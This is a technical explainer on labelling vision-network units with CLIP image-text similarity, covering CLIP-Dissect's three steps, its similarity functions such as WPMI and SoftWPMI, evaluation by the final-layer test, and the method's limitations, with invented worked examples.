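# Labelling vision units by CLIP image-text similarity

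## The labelling problem and the CLIP model

Labelling vision units by CLIP image-text similarity is a technique from interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A vision network processes an image through thousands of small internal parts, called units. Researchers can record how active each unit is on any image, but nothing in the network labels a unit as a detector for, say, dogs or stripes. The technique generates these labels automatically using CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021 and that scores how well a piece of text fits an image.

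### Units and their activations

A unit is any part of a network that outputs one number per image, called its activation on that image. A high activation means that the image contains something the unit detects. Activations have no natural scale, so an activation of 3 means little until we compare it with the unit's activations on other images.

The simplest unit is a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using fixed weights, and applies a simple function to the result. Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier already has a name, because it stands for a class such as "sea lion". People want to label the neurons in earlier layers, which have no names.

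In convolutional networks the usual unit is a channel. A channel applies one small filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of numbers called the activation map. Pooling reduces this grid to one number per image. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes the mean over all positions and follows earlier work in calling the whole channel a "neuron". Pooling discards location information. In the last block of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the map for a standard-sized image has 7 by 7 cells. A pattern that fills four cells with the value 6 and the rest with zero has a mean of 0.49. A faint texture with the value 0.49 in every cell has the same mean, although taking the maximum would easily separate the two.

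Sparse autoencoder features are a newer kind of unit, and they exist because neurons and channels are often hard to name at all. A single neuron may activate for several unrelated things; *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of one that activates for both cellphones and rulers. One common explanation is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the layer's activations on an image, a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$, and computes a much longer list $\phi(\mathbf{v})$ from which it then rebuilds the original:

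$$\phi(\mathbf{v}) = \sigma(W_{enc}^\top(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{b})), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}} = W_{dec}^\top\phi(\mathbf{v}) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are learned weights, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset, and the function $\sigma$ sets many entries to zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error while keeping most entries of $\phi(\mathbf{v})$ at zero, either by penalising their total size or by keeping only the K largest. Each entry of $\phi(\mathbf{v})$ is one feature, which corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations. Its value on an image is treated like any other activation.

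The result is often easier to name. The same paper trained sparse autoencoders on layers of CLIP's own image encoder and scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, with a maximum of 1. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best feature of a basic sparse autoencoder no wider than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and at 64 times the layer's width the best feature reached 1.00. These figures cover only the best units, so they don't show how similar the images for a typical feature are. In a study with 1,000 questions, people asked to pick the more uniform of two image sets agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two scores were far apart.

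### Too many units to inspect by hand

The obvious way to name a unit is to look at the images that activate it most and write down what they share. Oikarinen and Weng grant that this manual inspection gives high-quality explanations, but object that it takes a lot of effort. The last block of ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 channels. Sparse autoencoders add to the work because they are designed to have many features. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image model trained on images without labels or text. DINOv2 represents each small patch of an image with 768 numbers, which they used to build a dictionary of 32,000 features, with at most 8 active on any one patch. At one minute per feature, a person would need more than 500 hours to name them all.

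That work would also go out of date quickly. Fel and colleagues note that ordinary sparse autoencoders find different features in each training run (they used a variant designed to be more stable), so a hand-made list of names for one autoencoder may not fit its successor. People can also misname features. Among the features that matter for classification, Fel and colleagues found some that are active everywhere in an image except on the object. Someone who saw only the whole images would probably name such a feature after the object.

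Naming the parts of a network by what they detect can expose biases and likely failures before anyone relies on the network. Names also let people intervene on specific concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes experiments on LLaVA, a chat model that takes in pictures through CLIP's image encoder. By fixing the value of one feature in that encoder, the researchers could insert a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it, without changing any weights. This requires knowing which feature represents the concept. *ESSI* (2026), which deals with searching for features by concept, calls that search nontrivial and contrasts it with the more familiar approach of finding features first and labelling them afterwards.

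The two main automatic methods that came before CLIP-based labelling both depend on human annotation. Network Dissection (2017) compares a unit's activation maps with segmentation masks, which mark pixel by pixel where each concept appears in an image. MILAN (2022) uses a captioning model trained on descriptions that people wrote for sets of highly activating images. CLIP-based labelling needs no such annotation because CLIP has already learned from captions on the web which words go with which pictures.

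### How CLIP compares images and texts

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a word or sentence into an embedding of the same length. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes the ViT-B/32 version, in which the image encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and both encoders output 512 numbers.

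The score for an image and a text is the cosine similarity of their embeddings $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the embeddings do not affect it.

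Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, who described the model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trained both encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. The method is contrastive training. Each step takes a batch of pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption in the batch, which gives a square table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training then adjusts the encoders so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the others, and each caption higher with its own image. For image $i$, the quantity to minimise is

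$$-\log \frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}$$

where the embeddings now have length 1, $j$ runs over all captions in the batch, and $t$ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in cosine count. A matching term runs over the images for each caption. The procedure assumes that a caption fits only its own image, which is often false: a batch with two photographs of beaches has two captions that would do for either.

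Once trained, CLIP can classify images into categories chosen after training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes each category name into a short text, typically "A photo of a dog", and embeds all the texts. CLIP then assigns the image to the category whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. According to the documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP* code, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples.

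The same documentation includes a worked example with a drawing of how CLIP works and three candidate texts, "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The code multiplies each cosine by 100 and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities determine the differences between the cosines.

| Text | Probability | Cosine, compared with "a diagram" |
|---|---|---|
| a diagram | 0.9928 | |
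| a dog | 0.0042 | 0.055 lower |
| a cat | 0.0030 | 0.058 lower |

A gap of about 0.055 in cosine is thus enough for a near-certain verdict. Gaps this small are normal, because CLIP's cosines occupy a narrow band. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative one, and their values generally ran from about zero to about 0.4. Even an excellent caption scores far below 1, because training leaves image and text embeddings in separate regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gap does little harm when the task is to find the right caption, because that caption only has to score higher than the wrong ones, however low all the scores are. So a cosine of 0.3 does not mean a 30% fit, and may well be the best score on the list.

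The cosine measures fit reasonably well. Hessel and colleagues found that it agreed with human ratings of captions more closely than established measures that need human-written reference captions. They also tested CLIP on pairs of captions in which one had a single noun replaced with a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP scored the correct caption higher 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining 13% matter for labelling because such errors can lead to a unit being given the wrong name.

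### Softmax and sigmoid scores

The example above converts the scaled cosines into probabilities with the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each scaled cosine and divides the result by the sum of these powers over all the texts. The probabilities sum to 1, so if one word's probability rises, the total for the others must fall. This suits a question with exactly one right answer, but most photographs contain several things.

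In an invented example, a photograph of a dog and a cat has cosines of 0.27 with "dog", 0.27 with "cat" and 0.20 with "diagram". With the factor of 100, the softmax gives "dog" and "cat" just under 0.5 each. If "puppy" is added to the list, also at 0.27, "dog" and "cat" fall to about a third each for the same photograph, and "puppy" gets the same probability. The softmax can also give a high probability to a word that doesn't fit. A photograph of a bowl of soup might score 0.17 for "diagram" and 0.15 for each of "dog" and "cat", and the softmax would give "diagram" a probability of 0.79.

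A sigmoid score avoids this because it depends on only one word. The score is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Here $z = t\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) + b$, and the offset $b$ sets how high a cosine must be to count as a match. With $t = 100$ and $b = -25$, again chosen for illustration, "dog" and "cat" both score 0.88 for the first photograph and "diagram" scores 0.007. Adding "puppy" changes none of these scores. For the soup, all three words score below 0.001.

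One can apply a sigmoid to CLIP's cosines after training, but CLIP's training doesn't determine the offset, because adding the same amount to every cosine in the table leaves the softmax, and therefore the loss, unchanged. SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), uses a sigmoid during training. It keeps the two encoders and the cosine, but classifies each image-text pair as a match or a mismatch independently of the other pairs in the batch. The scale $t$ and offset $b$ are learned together with the encoders. Since nearly all pairs in a batch are mismatches, $b$ starts at −10, so that the model initially classifies almost every pair as a mismatch.

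In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) chose SigLIP for naming units for this reason. They wanted a table of how likely each concept is to be present in each image. Since most images contain several concepts, they expected softmax-trained models to do poorly, which was a sensible inference from how the models work. They also refitted SigLIP's scale and offset on ImageNet photographs, with broader categories added to the class labels, so that the scores would agree better with human judgements of what is in a picture.

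The same model can be used with different scores. The documentation of Hugging Face's *SigLIP* implementation applies a sigmoid to each label, but *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people who use SigLIP for classification typically apply a softmax because they want a single label. A labelling method also has to choose between the two, and the choice affects which words it can select.

### From scores to names

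A word matches a unit if the images that strongly activate the unit are the ones that CLIP scores highly for that word. The unit's label is the best-matching word from a list of candidates.

This works even when the network under study has no connection to language. DINOv2 was trained without captions, but CLIP can still score the images that activate a DINOv2 feature. It also works for any kind of unit that gives one number per image. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), one of the newer labelling methods, covers both pooled ResNet channels and sparse autoencoder features. The remaining question is how to measure the match between a list of activations and a list of CLIP scores, and CLIP-Dissect was an early and influential answer.

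## How CLIP-Dissect labels a unit

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, takes a trained network, a set of $N$ probing images and a list of $M$ candidate words, and returns one word for each unit. The probing images need no labels. In most of their experiments, they used the 20,000 most common English words as candidates and took the images from existing datasets such as ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

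### The three steps

Step 1 involves only CLIP. It gives each probing image $x_i$ an embedding $I_i$ and each candidate word $t_j$ an embedding $T_j$. Their products fill the concept-activation matrix $P$, which has one row per image and one column per word:

$$P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

The code that Oikarinen and Weng released first scales every embedding to length 1, so the matrix entries are cosine similarities. It gives CLIP only the word itself, such as "dog", instead of the usual "a photo of a dog". With 50,000 images and 20,000 words, the matrix has a billion entries, but none depends on the network under study, so the same matrix can be used for every unit of every network.

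Step 2 involves only the network. The same images go through it, and the program records how unit $k$ responds to each one. For a convolutional channel, a summary function $g$ pools the activation map $A_k(x_i)$ into one number, normally by taking the mean. Oikarinen and Weng's code also offers the maximum, which they chose when they wanted to compare their labels with human descriptions from the MILAN project. Together the $N$ results make up the unit's activation vector $q_k$. Its entry for image $x_i$ is

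$$(q_k)_i = g(A_k(x_i))$$

Step 3 compares this vector with each column of $P$. Both are lists of $N$ numbers, one per image and in the same order, so a similarity function can score how well they agree. The label is the word with the highest score:

$$\text{label}(k) = t_l, \qquad l = \arg\max_m\ \mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k; P)$$

Many functions could serve as $\mathrm{sim}$, and the choice strongly affects the labels. The default is SoftWPMI, which uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most.

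Only the images link the unit to the words, because CLIP doesn't process the network's activations and the network doesn't process text.

### A worked example

This example uses four invented photographs, three candidate words and one unit. The three middle columns of the table are the matrix $P$, and the last column is the activation vector $q$.

| Photograph | "dog" | "beach" | "kitchen" | Activation |
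|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 5 |
| Dog on a lawn | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Empty beach | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0 |

SoftWPMI is awkward to compute by hand, so this example uses Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The activations average 3, and their differences from that average are 2, 3, −2 and −3. The "dog" column averages 0.21, with differences of 0.05, 0.06, −0.05 and −0.06. Multiplying the differences pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.56. The square roots of the summed squared differences are 5.10 for the activations and 0.110 for "dog", and dividing 0.56 by their product gives a correlation of 0.99. The same calculation gives −0.05 for "beach" and −0.64 for "kitchen", so the unit's label is "dog".

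The photograph of the dog on the beach is not enough to choose between "dog" and "beach", because CLIP scores it almost equally for both words. The lawn and empty-beach photographs make it possible to tell the two labels apart. If the probing set had contained only the first and last photographs, the CLIP scores for both words would have correlated perfectly with the activations.

Step 3 also returns a word no matter how poor the fit. Without "dog" on the list, this unit would be labelled "beach" on a correlation of −0.05. One remedy is to ignore labels with low scores. Oikarinen and Weng set a cutoff of 0.16 for SoftWPMI, chosen so that human raters would rate the labels above it highly. By this standard, 77.8% of the units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were interpretable, as were 69.7% of those in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

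### Changing the words, the network or CLIP

The candidate words are easy to change because no step involves training or annotated images. Users can edit the words in a text file without changing the images, whereas adding a concept to Network Dissection requires new pixel masks. The words can also name things that don't appear in the images. With a probing set that contains no birds, CLIP-Dissect still found the right species for some bird-detecting units.

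The network is just as easy to change, because the procedure only needs one number per unit and image. A vision transformer, for example, has a list of numbers for each patch of the image instead of channels, plus one extra list, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. The code reads the units from the class token and ignores the patches. Oikarinen and Weng tried this on ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, trained to classify the objects in ImageNet. The most interpretable units in one of its last layers responded to places, with labels such as "kitchens" and "highways". They inspected only selected units and gave no accuracy figure for this network.

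Later measurements suggest that CLIP-Dissect works on transformers, but less well. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own labelling method on 100 units per network, using a test from *CoSy* (2024). In this test, an image generator draws pictures of the label and the network processes them. The score is the chance that the unit is more active on one of these pictures than on an ordinary control image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

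| Network | CLIP-Dissect | LINE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The test somewhat favours LINE because LINE also chooses its labels by generating pictures and measuring how strongly they activate the unit. Still, a score of 0.94 on the transformers means that there were words that activate these units, and CLIP-Dissect often failed to pick them.

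CLIP is the third replaceable part. Oikarinen and Weng expected their method to improve with better models of the same kind. They also warned that it might fail on networks for specialised tasks that CLIP covers poorly, such as classifying astronomical images. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) adapts the method to one such speciality by replacing CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model for mammograms, and using a list of mammography concepts. It keeps the three stages and SoftWPMI.

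### Labelling sparse autoencoder features

Researchers now also use CLIP-Dissect to label sparse autoencoder features, which were not part of the original experiments. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on a late layer of CLIP's image encoder. They labelled the features with CLIP-Dissect, using the 1,197 concept names from Broden, the annotated image collection that Network Dissection uses. CLIP-Dissect assigned all but 44 of these names to at least one feature.

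Kulkarni and colleagues also used the winning similarity score to measure how interpretable each feature is. This takes little extra computation, but a low score is ambiguous because the feature may respond to nothing in particular, or the right word may be missing from the list. They also used the label to measure how well a feature can steer the chat model LLaVA. They set one feature to a high value, asked LLaVA for a one-word description of a blank white image, and compared the answer with the feature's CLIP-Dissect label. A wrong label can therefore make a good feature look useless for steering. Such errors matter because they deleted more than half of the features based on the two scores combined. They acknowledge that their approach depends on how reliable CLIP-Dissect's labels are.

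### Losing the location

The main limitation Oikarinen and Weng name is that CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active. Pooling removes this information from the activations, and CLIP gives each word only one score for the whole image. Suppose a unit responds to the snow in photographs of huskies. Its activation map would show activity in the snow around the dog, but $q_k$ records only that husky photographs activate the unit, so CLIP-Dissect may well label it "husky".

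The problem is worst in early layers, where units tend to respond to colours and textures that can appear anywhere. In the first layer of ResNet-152, Oikarinen and Weng found a unit that responds to white backgrounds. CLIP-Dissect missed this entirely, and they call it the worst example of confusing a concept with the objects that accompany it. They used the maximum as the summary function, so the failure is not specific to the mean. CLIP-Dissect still labelled many early units correctly, especially those for colours.

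Giving up location also allows CLIP-Dissect to use labels for things with no outline. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes running CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on ResNet-50 with 100 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied labels and sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding". It also tended towards abstract words like "fostering" and "bibliographic". Network Dissection would never produce the label "fostering", because nobody could draw a mask around it in a photograph, but such a word may not help a reader understand the unit.

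### The final-layer test

Checking a label requires knowing what the unit detects, and for most units this is unknown. The exceptions are a classifier's output units, which already have class names. Oikarinen and Weng therefore proposed labelling the output units as if their meaning were unknown, then comparing the labels with the class names. This can be called the final-layer test. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) applied it to 100 output units of ResNet-50 and describes it as a common approach.

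One of two ways to make the comparison is exact-match accuracy, the percentage of units whose label is the class name itself. It makes sense only if the class names are among the candidate words. For a network trained on Places365, Oikarinen and Weng therefore had to restrict a comparison with Network Dissection to the 267 of 365 classes whose names appear in Broden. Accuracy also ignores how close a wrong label is, so labelling a "sea lion" unit "seal" is scored the same as labelling it "toaster".

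The other measure is closeness, which gives partial credit. A text encoder turns the label and the class name into embeddings, and the score is their cosine similarity, averaged over all the units. Oikarinen and Weng used two encoders, CLIP's own text encoder and a sentence encoder called all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet). One set of CLIP-Dissect labels scored 0.79 with CLIP's encoder and 0.53 with mpnet, so a closeness score means little except when compared with other methods' scores from the same encoder. Mpnet also provides a more independent measure, because CLIP was used in choosing the labels.

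With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates and ImageNet photographs as probing images, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of ResNet-50's output units exactly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The procedure clearly works on these units, but they are among the easiest to label. Training pushed each one to respond to a single thing with a short English name, that name is among the candidates, and the probing images include 50 photographs of the thing. A hidden unit may respond to several unrelated things, or to a pattern that has no name.

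In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) don't consider closeness to a "correct" description very reliable in general, because it assumes that each unit has one. The assumption is reasonable for output units, which they still use as known cases for comparing evaluation measures, but they think it is false for many hidden units.

Output units also have no activation map, so the test cannot detect any harm from ignoring location. The missing map can also exclude competing methods that require one, which is why *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* left MILAN out of its final-layer comparison.

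*CoSy* reports scores for 50 units from each of several layers of ResNet-18, and the labels of every method tested were worse in the lower layers. CLIP-Dissect still scored fairly high throughout, so its success is not limited to output units, but the 95% figure is probably too optimistic for the rest of the network. Another reason for caution is that Oikarinen and Weng tuned the settings of WPMI, a simpler version of SoftWPMI, on the output units of ResNet-50, and then compared the similarity functions on the same kind of unit.

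## Similarity functions that compare activations with CLIP scores

The last step of CLIP-Dissect computes a single similarity score from a unit's activations and one word's CLIP scores. Oikarinen and Weng compared four functions for this step and found that the choice greatly affects the labels. This invented example, with six photographs and two candidate words, shows how the functions differ.

| Photograph | Activation | "dog" | "photo" |
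|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Dog" is the better label because its two highest scores are for the two photographs that activate the unit most. "Photo" fits every photograph equally well, so it doesn't explain why the unit activates more on some than on others.

### Cosine similarity

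The simplest function is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Writing $P_{:,m}$ for the column of the concept-activation matrix that belongs to word $t_m$, it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k;P)=\frac{P_{:,m}^\top q_k}{\|P_{:,m}\|\,\|q_k\|}$$

For "dog", the products of activations and scores add up to 4.46, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors (8.77 and 0.524) gives 0.971. The same calculation for "photo" gives 0.977, so cosine similarity is higher for "photo", even though that word is useless as a label.

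The cause is the unit's baseline activation of 3 on every photograph, which makes its activation vector resemble the constant list for "photo". If we subtract 3 from every activation, "dog" scores 0.76 and "photo" only 0.55. CLIP's scores worsen the problem because they are nearly all positive and lie in a narrow band, so every column looks rather like a constant list. Oikarinen and Weng similarly think that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that don't activate the unit highly.

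In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how a constant baseline in the activations affects each similarity function. They used a network with units trained to detect named bird attributes, and measured how consistently each function scored correct unit-label pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Adding 1 to every activation lowered the result for cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04 and did not change the results for the other functions. (The paper's text gives 0.99 and 0.01 for this experiment, a similarly large drop.) A constant shift doesn't matter functionally in a hidden layer, because the next layer can cancel it with its own offsets.

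They recommend Pearson correlation instead, which is the cosine similarity of the two lists after subtracting each list's mean. In the example, "dog" has a correlation of 0.81, and "photo" has none because its CLIP scores don't vary.

### Rank reorder

Rank reorder measures whether a word's CLIP scores put the images in the same order as the activations do. It takes the unit's activation values and hands them out again in the order of the CLIP scores. The image with the highest score for the word gets the largest activation, the next image gets the second largest, and so on. This produces a new vector $q'_k$, and the similarity is minus its distance from the real one:

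$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k;P)=-\|q'_k-q_k\|_p, \qquad \|v\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For "dog", photographs 1 and 2 get the values 5 and 4, and all the others get 3. These values match the real activation vector exactly, so "dog" scores 0, the highest possible score. A word that fitted photograph 3 best and photograph 2 second best would produce (3, 4, 5, 3, 3, 3). With $p=3$, which Oikarinen and Weng used, its score is $-(8+8)^{1/3}$, or about −2.5. The baseline doesn't affect the score here because subtracting one vector from the other cancels it.

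Oikarinen and Weng applied the function only to the 5% of images that activate the unit most, which is 2,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Some restriction like this seems necessary because most images neither activate a given unit nor show its concept, and their order is close to noise. Spearman correlation, which compares the order of all the images, scored only 0.09 in Oikarinen and colleagues' later comparison of functions on units with known meanings, while Pearson correlation scored 0.88.

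A word's CLIP scores could rank the top images in the right order, though, even if the word fits none of them well. Oikarinen and Weng's released code corrects for this, although the published formula does not. The code divides the error by the square root of the word's average CLIP score on these images, so a word that fits them well gets a smaller error. It also divides by the average error of random reorderings, which is the same for every word and so changes the size of a unit's scores but not its label.

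The reordering is slow. In the logs published with the code, labelling 1,000 units from 20,000 words on ImageNet images took 2 minutes 46 seconds with rank reorder and about 4 seconds with SoftWPMI.

### WPMI

WPMI stands for weighted pointwise mutual information. Pointwise mutual information compares how probable a word is given some evidence with how probable it is in general. Here the evidence is $B_k$, the set of images that activate unit $k$ most:

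$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t_m,q_k)=\log p(t_m\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t_m)$$

The weight in the name is $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the function penalises words that are probable anyway. MILAN, the captioning method, also uses weighted pointwise mutual information, but trains two models to estimate it. CLIP-Dissect computes it from the concept-activation matrix in three steps.

First, a softmax over the candidate words turns each image's row of CLIP scores into probabilities, where $a$ controls how sharply they favour the best-fitting words:

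$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_n e^{aP_{i,n}}}$$

Second, Oikarinen and Weng define $p(t_m\mid B_k)$ as the probability that the word applies to all the images in the set, which they take to be the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\log p(t_m\mid B_k)=\sum_{x_i\in B_k}\log p(t_m\mid x_i)$$

Third, they need $p(t_m)$, the probability that the word describes a random set of images. They estimate this prior by averaging over the top-image sets of all the units $C$ in the layer:

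$$p(t_m)\approx\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\ \prod_{x_i\in B_j}p(t_m\mid x_i)$$

Their settings were $a=2$, $\lambda=0.6$ and the top 28 images.

In practice, one image with a low CLIP score has little effect on the product, although a probability near zero would be enough to rule out a word. The logarithm of the softmax is $aP_{i,m}$ minus a term that is the same for every word, so the first part of WPMI ranks the words by the sum of their CLIP scores on the top images. If one image scores 0.15 lower than the others, the logarithm of the word's product falls by $2\times0.15=0.3$, as it would if the scores of all 28 images fell by about 0.005. Without the prior, WPMI would therefore give the same word as comparing each text embedding with the average embedding of the top images, which is the starting point of methods such as SemanticLens.

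If the top set in the example is only the first two photographs, the sum is 0.59 for "dog" and 0.40 for "photo". The baseline doesn't matter because WPMI uses the activations only to select the images.

### SoftWPMI

WPMI requires choosing in advance how many images belong in $B_k$. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the right number is unclear and may differ between units. SoftWPMI instead gives each image $x_i$ a probability $s_i$ of belonging to $B_k$.

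To derive the formula, consider what one image contributes to the product in WPMI. If the image belongs to the set, it contributes the factor $p(t_m\mid x_i)$. If it doesn't, it contributes a factor of 1, which changes nothing. The expected factor is therefore

$$s_i\,p(t_m\mid x_i)+(1-s_i)=1+s_i\big(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\big)$$

Assuming that each image's membership is independent of the others', the expected product is the product of these expected factors. Taking the logarithm gives

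$$\log\mathbb{E}[p(t_m\mid B_k)]=\sum_i\log\Big(1+s_i\big(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\big)\Big)$$

Images with $s_i=0$ add nothing to the sum. If every $s_i$ is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to WPMI. SoftWPMI estimates the prior as before, by averaging the expected products over the units in the layer, and subtracts $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the prior.

Oikarinen and Weng considered computing the membership probability from the activation, but found that using the image's rank worked best. The probability falls linearly from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all other images. The remaining settings are $a=10$ and $\lambda=1$.

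Soft membership limits how much one mismatched image can lower a word's score. Even if $p(t_m\mid x_i)$ is zero, the expected factor is $1-s_i$, which is 0.002 at rank 1 and 0.03 at rank 100. The image therefore adds at least $\log 0.002\approx-6.2$ to the sum at rank 1 and at least $\log 0.03\approx-3.5$ at rank 100, while a perfect match would add zero. The smaller penalty at rank 100 makes sense because that image is more likely to be included by accident.

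### How large the probabilities are

These limits matter only if CLIP gives matching words probabilities well above 0.002, and with the default settings it doesn't. CLIP's scores are cosines that lie roughly between 0 and 0.4. Suppose a word scores 0.1 higher than every other word on the list, which is a clear match for CLIP. The table gives the word's probability in three situations, and how much more it adds to the sum at rank 1 than each of the other words does.

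| Candidate words | $a$ | Probability of the matching word | Advantage at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.00014 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0027 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.52 | 5.6 |

In the usual case, shown in the first row, the probability is about a fifteenth of the 0.002 that remains for a complete mismatch, so matches and mismatches both end up close to this floor. Even a gap of 0.3 would give a probability of only 0.001. The floor separates a few strong matches from everything else, as the derivation suggests, only in the last row, which uses the scale of 100 from OpenAI's zero-shot example. Oikarinen and Weng describe $p(t_m\mid x_i)$ as the probability that CLIP assigns when used as a classifier, but with $a=10$ the distribution is much flatter than the classifier's.

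When the probabilities are this small, the logarithm is almost a straight line:

$$\log\big(1-s_i+s_i\,p\big)\approx\log(1-s_i)+\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}\,p$$

The first term is the same for every word. With 20,000 candidates, SoftWPMI therefore ranks words by a score very close to a weighted sum of their softmax probabilities, before it subtracts the prior. The weight $s_i/(1-s_i)$ is 499 for the top image and about 33 for the 100th, and the top 20 images account for half of the total weight. A mismatched image has a limited effect mainly because it is one term in a sum, and even the top image has only about 5% of the weight.

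The falling weights probably help on output units. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so at least half of a unit's top 100 images must belong to other classes. If the 50 photographs of the unit's own class rank first, they carry about 77% of the weight.

The fixed number of 100 images could cause problems for sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to be inactive on most images. If a feature is active on only 30 probing images, the code fills the other 70 places with images on which the feature is zero, in whatever order the sorting routine returns them, and those 70 images receive 38% of the weight.

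Ordinary WPMI cannot distinguish between units when the probing set is so small that every image counts as a top image. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* describes such an experiment with 84 mammograms, half of them showing breast implants. Every unit would have had the same set $B_k$, and therefore the same WPMI score for a given word. SoftWPMI still works because its weights depend on rank. For one unit in the last layer, four of the five best concepts mentioned implants, and four of the five images that activated it most showed them.

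### How the prior changes the label

With $\lambda=1$, a SoftWPMI score is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's expected fit to this unit to its average fit to the units in the layer. Oikarinen and Weng used a cutoff of 0.16 to decide whether a unit is interpretable. At that score, the word fits the unit about 17% better than it fits the average unit.

The prior demotes words that fit the top images of many units, such as "photo", which applies to almost any picture, and words that CLIP scores highly for most images. It also demotes words for what many units in the layer have in common, even when those words are correct. The following invented example shows this for a unit that detects dogs. The fits are in arbitrary units, and the scores are the logarithms of the ratios.

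| | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to this unit | 6 | 8 |
| Average fit in a mixed layer | 2 | 5 |
| Score in the mixed layer | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Average fit in a layer full of dog units | 6 | 7 |
| Score in that layer | 0 | 0.13 |

The unit, its top images and the CLIP scores are the same in both layers, but the label changes from "dog" to "animal". A SoftWPMI label therefore describes what distinguishes a unit from the units scored alongside it, which is often but not always what the unit detects. Labelling only some of a layer's units may give them different labels than labelling the whole layer.

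In the released code, the average includes the unit being labelled, so if that is the only unit, its fit equals the average and every word scores exactly zero.

The same property makes it risky to compare scores between networks, because a higher average score may only mean that one network's units differ more from one another. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* makes such comparisons and reports higher average scores for a network trained on mammograms than for one trained on everyday photographs.

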